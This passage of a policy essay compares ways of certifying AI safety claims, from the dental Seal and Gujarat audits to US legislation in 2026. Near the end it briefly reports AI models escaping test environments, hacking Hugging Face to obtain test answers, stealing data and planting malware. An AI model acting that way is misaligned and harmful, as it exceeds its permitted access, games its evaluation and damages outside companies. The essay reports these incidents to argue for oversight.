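The ADA can partly resist pressure from the companies that pay it, because only the ADA can grant the Seal and hundreds of products carry it. A certifier of frontier models might have only six large clients. If they all paid the same fee, refusing one could cost the certifier a sixth of its income.

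The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required certain plants to have yearly environmental audits, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the system for about half of them:

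- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers that would pass.

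Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

The experiment tested these changes largely as a package, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. The law also required the plants to accept an audit, and a regulator could punish them for what it found, whereas an AI developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can decline a voluntary mark. Random assignment also requires several competent auditors to choose from, and very few organisations could currently review the broad claim about catastrophic risk. Checking a verdict on that claim would also be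 harder than re-measuring the pollution from a chimney.

The narrow claim about unconfirmed spending suits the Gujarat system much better. Developers could pay a standard fee into a fund, which would pick a laboratory at random and have another laboratory repeat one test in five. If a test of 3,000 errands costs $19,000, the repeats would add about $3,800 to the average review. If a laboratory falsified five reports, there would be a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one would be checked.

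The Seal falls between the two systems in Gujarat, since manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory but the ADA can check the results.

### Candidates for the ADA's role in AI

No single profession stands between AI developers and their customers. In most countries, software engineers don't need a licence, and many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. People often use an AI assistant because it came with their phone or their employer bought it, and they don't regularly see a professional who could recommend a safer one.

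**Nonprofit evaluators.** METR probably has the strongest record of testing and criticizing developers' claims about catastrophic risk. It has relied on donations instead of charging developers for evaluations, so it loses no fee by criticizing them. But it needs access, which developers can withdraw, and the field is small. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, as did Brundage, whose institute, AVERI, has mainly worked on how audits should be done. AVERI could write the requirements and leave the testing to other organisations, much as the ADA does with its laboratories.

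**Government institutes.** UK AISI has technical staff, public funding and no need to please paying clients. But ministers can change its priorities, and in 2025 both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Governments also want investment from AI companies and buy their products. UK AISI can publish an unfavourable result, but it cannot stop a release.

**An industry body** could certify AI safety claims. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and safety practices. It has access to plenty of expertise, but its members would be judging their own products. The ADA represents dentists, not toothpaste manufacturers, so it isn't a precedent for this. FINRA, which Hassabis recommends as a model, can discipline the firms that fund it because the law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises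 it. Some bills to license AI verifiers would also put private checkers under public supervision.

**Commercial certifiers and insurers.** The company behind the AIUC-1 standard also offers insurance for AI agents. An insurer has a reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier lacks, because it pays when the product fails. Suppose it covers an assistant that handles a million errands a day, and each unapproved payment costs $50. If the assistant makes an unapproved payment on 1 in 10,000 errands, the insurer should expect to pay about $1.8 million a year. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, it should expect to pay about $18 million. Fire insurers had a similar reason to support Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894. But insurers limit what they will pay, and none could cover the worst catastrophes, so this incentive works for the narrow claim but largely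 fails for the broad one.

**Sector bodies.** Organisations that already inspect hospitals, banks or schools could add AI to their inspections. They know how people use the products and the consequences of an error, but they would usually have to bring in experts on the models.

| Candidate | Expertise on frontier models | Main source of money | Main threat to independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
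| METR and similar nonprofits | High | Donors | Need for access | Can withhold an endorsement |
| Government institutes | High | Taxpayers | Political priorities | Can publish bad results, but not block a release |
| Industry body | High | Developers | Members judge themselves | Weak unless the law adds to it |
| Commercial certifiers | Varies | Applicants | Fear of losing clients | Can withhold a certificate |
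| Insurers | Growing | Premiums | Wish to sell more policies | Can refuse cover or raise the price |
| Sector bodies | Usually limited | The organisations they inspect | Close ties to their sector | Strong where accreditation matters |

A commercial or nonprofit certifier could certify the narrow claim if it adopted the payment rules from Gujarat. The broad claim needs an organisation that can survive without the developers' money and obtain deep access, so METR and the government institutes are better placed to review it.

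### The Joint Commission

The nearest parallel to the ADA's role is that of the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit that inspects and accredits most American hospitals. Associations of doctors and hospitals founded it in 1951, and the ADA joined as a corporate member in 1979.

In June 2025 the Joint Commission announced a partnership on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. Their first guidance, published that September, covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. The partners planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

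Like the Seal, such a certificate would be backed by a professional body and reach the public through people who treat patients. But it would cover how a hospital uses AI, not whether a product works. Suppose a hospital uses software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The hospital could earn the certificate by having doctors check every draft, even if the software often invents symptoms. A certified hospital would still have good reason to ask the seller how often that happens, and those questions would create demand for a mark on the product itself.

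Hospitals pay the Joint Commission for accreditation, which gives the commission the usual conflict of interest. Two features of the American system counteract this. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, accepts accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions, so losing accreditation can be very expensive. Government inspectors also revisit a sample of accredited hospitals, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. A voluntary certificate for AI would not automatically come with either safeguard.

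### Tests of a certifier's independence

Buyers and journalists can ask these questions of any certifier. If it won't answer them, they should give its mark less weight.

- Who appoints the reviewers, and can the same people remove them after an unwelcome decision? The ADA's trustees could reshape the Council, so its scientific rules alone did not make it independent.
- Who writes the decision? The reviewers should write it themselves, and nobody else should announce the result before they vote.
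- Does the decision cite evidence and record dissent? The vitamin D announcement of 1945 did neither.
- How much of the certifier's income comes from its largest client? It should be able to lose that client without dismissing staff.
- Who chooses the tester? A draw by lot is best, and a choice by the applicant is worst.
- Does another organisation repeat a random sample of the tests, and does the certifier publish how often the results differ?
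- What else does the certifier want from applicants? Advertising, consulting work, shares, free computing and future jobs can all matter as much as the fee.
- Can an applicant stop the review, or take its business to another certifier, without the public finding out?
- How many applicants has the certifier refused, and has it ever published a finding that hurt its own funders?

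## Making the mark count: participation, misuse and the law

A careful, independent certifier achieves little if developers ignore its mark. Developers of good products have to seek the mark, developers of bad ones must be unable to earn or copy it, and losing it has to harm the developer.

### Who would look for the mark

Crest's market share jumped after the Council recognized it, partly because switching toothpaste is easy. But someone who switches AI assistants may lose saved conversations and connections to other software, and the safer assistant may be less capable.

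App users also have little money at stake. Suppose an assistant makes an unapproved $50 payment on 1 in 1,000 purchases. A person who makes 100 purchases a year would lose about $5 a year on average, and a certified assistant that fails a tenth as often would save them $4.50. Few people will study a mark to save that much. A company whose staff make a million purchases a year would save $45,000, which is easily enough to pay someone to read the certifier's report.

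Insurers might respond too. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers struggle to cover frontier AI because they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. An insurer could charge less to cover an assistant certified for the narrow claim about unconfirmed spending. Governments can require a mark in their purchasing contracts without passing a new law. A new mark would therefore probably spread among business and government customers first, and reach app users later, if at all.

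### When the worst sellers want the seal most

A mark that buyers trust also attracts sellers who don't deserve it. Edelman (2009) measured this effect in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* by studying TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

To find out how sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program that a site offered, using a separate virtual computer for each one, and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine.

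| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

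P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the figures were 0.17% and 0.38%, so a shopper who saw the seal should have become more suspicious. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week.

Economists call the cause adverse selection. When one side of a deal cannot tell good participants from bad, the bad ones are often the most eager to take part, as when people who expect to fall ill buy the most health insurance. Suppose a seal costs $8,000. A well-known honest shop would gain $5,000 in sales from the seal, so it doesn't buy one, while an unknown site that spreads spyware would gain $50,000, so it does. If the certifier required that site to give up $60,000 of spyware income first, the site would not apply. The seal's reputation would then improve, and the honest shop might find it worth buying.

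The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members also rose, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. He suggests that respectable founding members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less trustworthy sites later profited from it while users were slow to notice.

The study has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which the rules of TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. Those figures show some effort at the application stage, but not how members behaved afterwards. The difference also remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Whatever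 the rules covered, users seem to have read the seal as a general promise of good conduct, and they would probably read a mark for confirmed payments as a promise that the assistant is safe.

BBBOnLine's better result rests on only three bad sites. If its certified sites had been as likely to be bad as any others, the expected number would have been about seven, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, which created a backlog. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it then closed the programme to new applicants. A strict AI certifier could have the same trouble attracting enough products for buyers to recognize its mark.

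Members of TRUSTe also had little reason to fear losing the seal. The company had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman proposed that regulators make certifiers publish complaints. An AI certifier could do so voluntarily. Customers could also give AI companies a financial reason to keep the mark by writing contracts that let customers leave without penalty if a company loses it.

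### Stopping misuse

Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, a certification mark differs from a brand name because its owner certifies other people's products and may not make or market them. The owner must control how others use the mark, allow its use only for certification, and not discriminate against any product that meets the standard. An owner that breaks these rules can lose the registration. Anthropic therefore could not own a certification mark for Claude, and a certifier could not refuse a qualifying developer because it disliked the company's politics.

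The owner can sue anyone who copies the mark or keeps using it after losing permission. But trademark law does not require the standard behind the mark to be good.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, states in its Endorsement Guides that an organisation's endorsement must fairly reflect its collective judgement. A body that an advertiser presents as expert must have used real expertise or suitable standards. Advertisers must also disclose connections with an endorser that would affect how buyers weigh the endorsement. The guides explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive practices, and are not separate laws.

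The FTC has acted against well-known seals before. In 1939 it filed a complaint against Hearst over Good Housekeeping magazine, alleging "misleading and deceptive acts and practices" in issuing guaranties and seals of approval, according to Time's *The Press*. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped yearly rechecks of its members more than 1,000 times.

### The Listerine case

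A company can earn a seal honestly and still make a false claim next to it. Pfizer's mouthwash Listerine had the Seal in 2004, when Pfizer began telling consumers that Listerine was "as effective as floss". The Johnson & Johnson company that made the leading dental floss sued for false advertising. Judge Denny Chin described the ADA's part in detail in his opinion, *McNeil-PPC, Inc. v. Pfizer Inc.* (2005).

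Pfizer relied on two six-month trials, which began with 319 and 362 people with mild to moderate gingivitis. Researchers randomly assigned them to add Listerine, floss or a dummy rinse to their brushing. Listerine did at least as well as floss. But the flossers were unsupervised at home after an initial lesson, and some of their plaque scores had improved more at three months than at six, which suggests their technique got worse.

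The ADA, which reviews advertising that shows the Seal, considered this claim several times:

- In 2002 Pfizer asked to use the claim in advertisements to dentists. One of the ADA's consultants objected that a fair comparison needed people who were flossing effectively. Another warned that readers would think Listerine and floss were interchangeable.
- In June 2002 the Council approved the claim for patients with mild to moderate gingivitis, but only in advertising to professionals, because consumers might stop flossing. It refused the claim "equally essential as flossing".
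- In March 2004 the ADA approved the claim for consumers, provided that the advertisements mentioned mild to moderate gingivitis and told people to floss daily.
- Pfizer found this wording too technical. In May 2004 the ADA accepted a shorter version that no longer mentioned the severity of the gingivitis.

Chin ordered Pfizer to stop making the claim while the case continued, because the floss maker was likely to win. The trials had excluded people with more serious gum disease, and they showed only that Listerine was "as effective as improperly-used floss". In a survey, 50% of people who watched the commercial took it to mean that Listerine could replace floss. Among people who did not recall seeing the commercial, 19% thought so too, so the commercial had probably misled the difference, 31% of viewers.

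Pfizer relied heavily on the ADA's approval. Chin called the approval significant but "not controlling", noting that the ADA's consultants had disagreed and that the ADA had worried about misleading consumers. He concluded that the ADA was "simply wrong" to approve the message. The ADA was not a defendant, and Chin did not rule on whether Listerine deserved the Seal. CBS News reported that Pfizer withdrew the advertisements, and Packaging World's *Pfizer swallows $2 million correction* reported that the company announced a $2 million effort to remove the claim from packages.

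A developer might similarly advertise that its assistant is "as careful as a human buyer" after a trial in which the humans were rushed. The certifier should check whether the comparison was fair, and should refuse any claim that is true only with a qualification the developer considers too technical to print. The courts are a slow remedy. Chin ruled about seven months after the consumer campaign began, by which time Listerine's sales had risen by at least 10%. Most frontier models would have had a successor within those seven months.

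### When the certifier is careless

The best-known case on a certifier's own liability is *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969). A woman was badly hurt when she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in new shoes that carried Good Housekeeping's seal. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's owner, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. A California appeals court held that someone who endorses a product for profit must use ordinary care before doing so. The court let her pursue the claim without deciding whether Hearst had been careless or the shoes were dangerous.

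The court refused to hold Hearst liable for every defective pair of shoes, because a seal implies at most that someone tested samples. An AI certifier that ran 3,000 test errands competently would probably not be liable just because a later errand went wrong, but it might be if it had never run the tests.

The court also relied on the rule that someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to a third person they should have expected to endanger. If a hospital relied on a carelessly issued certificate for software that sets drug doses, an injured patient might have a claim even if they had never seen the mark.

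This precedent offers little help to someone who loses money to an unapproved payment. According to Justia's summary of *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc.*, a shopper objected to the "American Humane Certified" label on chicken, but the negligence claim against the certifier failed because nobody was physically injured. Another legal theory covers information supplied in business, but the law firm Severson says it protects only the limited group for whom the information was meant. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications at all. An AI certifier that wants app users to trust its mark could promise them compensation for careless testing.

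There have also been few rulings like *Hanberry*. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the only reported decision in the state to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. Vague endorsements can be hard to challenge. In *Levay v. AARP, Inc.* (2019), customers said they had understood an endorsement by AARP, a membership group for older Americans, to mean that an insurance policy was the best for seniors. The court found "best" too vague to support a claim. Hearst's similar defence for calling the shoes "good ones" failed in *Hanberry*. Even so, a certifier may be safer in court if it prints "Trusted AI" than if it prints a failure rate. Buyers should prefer the failure rate because it is easier to challenge.

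### What the law now requires

A voluntary mark adds to whatever the law already demands of developers. Few of those demands include a compulsory outside check.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties of large frontier developers | Is an outside check of safety compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general frontier AI law | No |
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | Not under the main frontier law, SB 53 |
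| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, law enacted July 2026 | Annual independent audits | Yes |
| European Union | Test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft | Not in general |

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained using more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice goes beyond the text of the AI Act and calls for outside evaluators in many cases. The EU also requires third-party checks for some other AI products, such as certain medical devices.

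California's new scheme for certifying independent evaluators does not require developers to use them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes another California law, SB 1119, that requires outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Lawmakers can evidently require an outside check for one kind of product and harm without settling the larger argument about frontier models.

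At the federal level, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It commits participating companies to internal controls, independent external auditors, and an independent committee to review the findings. Lau and colleagues describe the accord as voluntary. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

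### Licensed verifiers in Congress

Two federal proposals would give outside checkers legal standing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one of these, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page draft for public comment on June 4, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

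Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains how the draft's independent verification organisations (IVOs) would work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would license them. They would test frontier models for catastrophic risk with their own tools, and keep checking the models afterwards. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the IVO would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that had opted in, who could ask a court to stop the developer or penalize it. The IVO could not halt a model itself. Fathom views the draft favourably, as would be expected of a group that campaigns for this approach.

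In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties grow with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield write that the bill's IVOs would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. A compliance review does not assess this. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, counters that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verifiers are truly independent.

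Neither proposal had become law by early December. In late August, a Democratic member was still pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

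Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to persist but thinks the result could lead to a federal standard.

### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC can already examine safety claims under existing law. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents while investigating possible consumer protection violations, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Axios reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

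The inquiry shows that developers already take a legal risk when they publish safety claims, although a subpoena is only a demand for information and not a finding that a company broke the law. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive whether or not a certifier had approved it. Either side could use records from the certifier's review as evidence.

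The FTC has some ties to the politics of AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, and the White House has favoured voluntary self-policing by the industry.

### Private standards or public rules

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue for relying mainly on voluntary standards that companies, researchers and civic groups write together. They say such standards draw on people who know the technology, adapt quickly, work easily across borders and let competing approaches coexist. They call this a "second-best" solution and concede that standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the process. They reply that critics should compare standards with actual laws, not with an ideal law that is expert, democratic and fast.

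That demand is fair, and Congress's record in 2026 supports it. But Mueller and Yoo mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation. The IVO proposals combine the two, with a public agency setting the goals and private experts doing the tests, so a compulsory system could keep many of the advantages of private standards.

A voluntary mark may also delay a law. According to Edelman, TRUSTe's founding companies preferred private certification to the privacy rules the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, and TRUSTe's later record shows what the FTC had accepted in its place. Nobody can know whether strict rules would have followed without the seals. An AI certifier could reduce this risk by stating publicly that its mark is no substitute for legislation and by letting lawmakers adopt its tests.

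The stronger objection is that a voluntary mark cannot stop a dangerous product. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25, 2026, and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. OpenAI made these decisions itself, and a competitor could have decided differently.

Unlike a weak toothpaste, a dangerous model can hurt people who never chose to use it, and market pressure does little to protect them. Freedman and Hadfield recount how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test they were taking. In July, Anthropic found three incidents in its test records that began when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Each hit an outside company, and the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another.

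Suppose a safeguard costs $10 per customer and prevents $2 of harm to that customer and $50 of harm to strangers. It is worth having, but a customer who considers only their own losses will not pay for it, however honest and well known the mark is. A law can make the developer install the safeguard or pay for the damage. Fathom would therefore make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and leave it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. That division fits the broad and narrow claims well, although even the narrow claim concerns strangers when an assistant spends money from someone else's account.

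The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other companies happened during testing, and at least one of the models involved was not yet on sale. A mark on finished products would not have covered that model, so rules against this kind of harm have to apply while a model is being built and tested.
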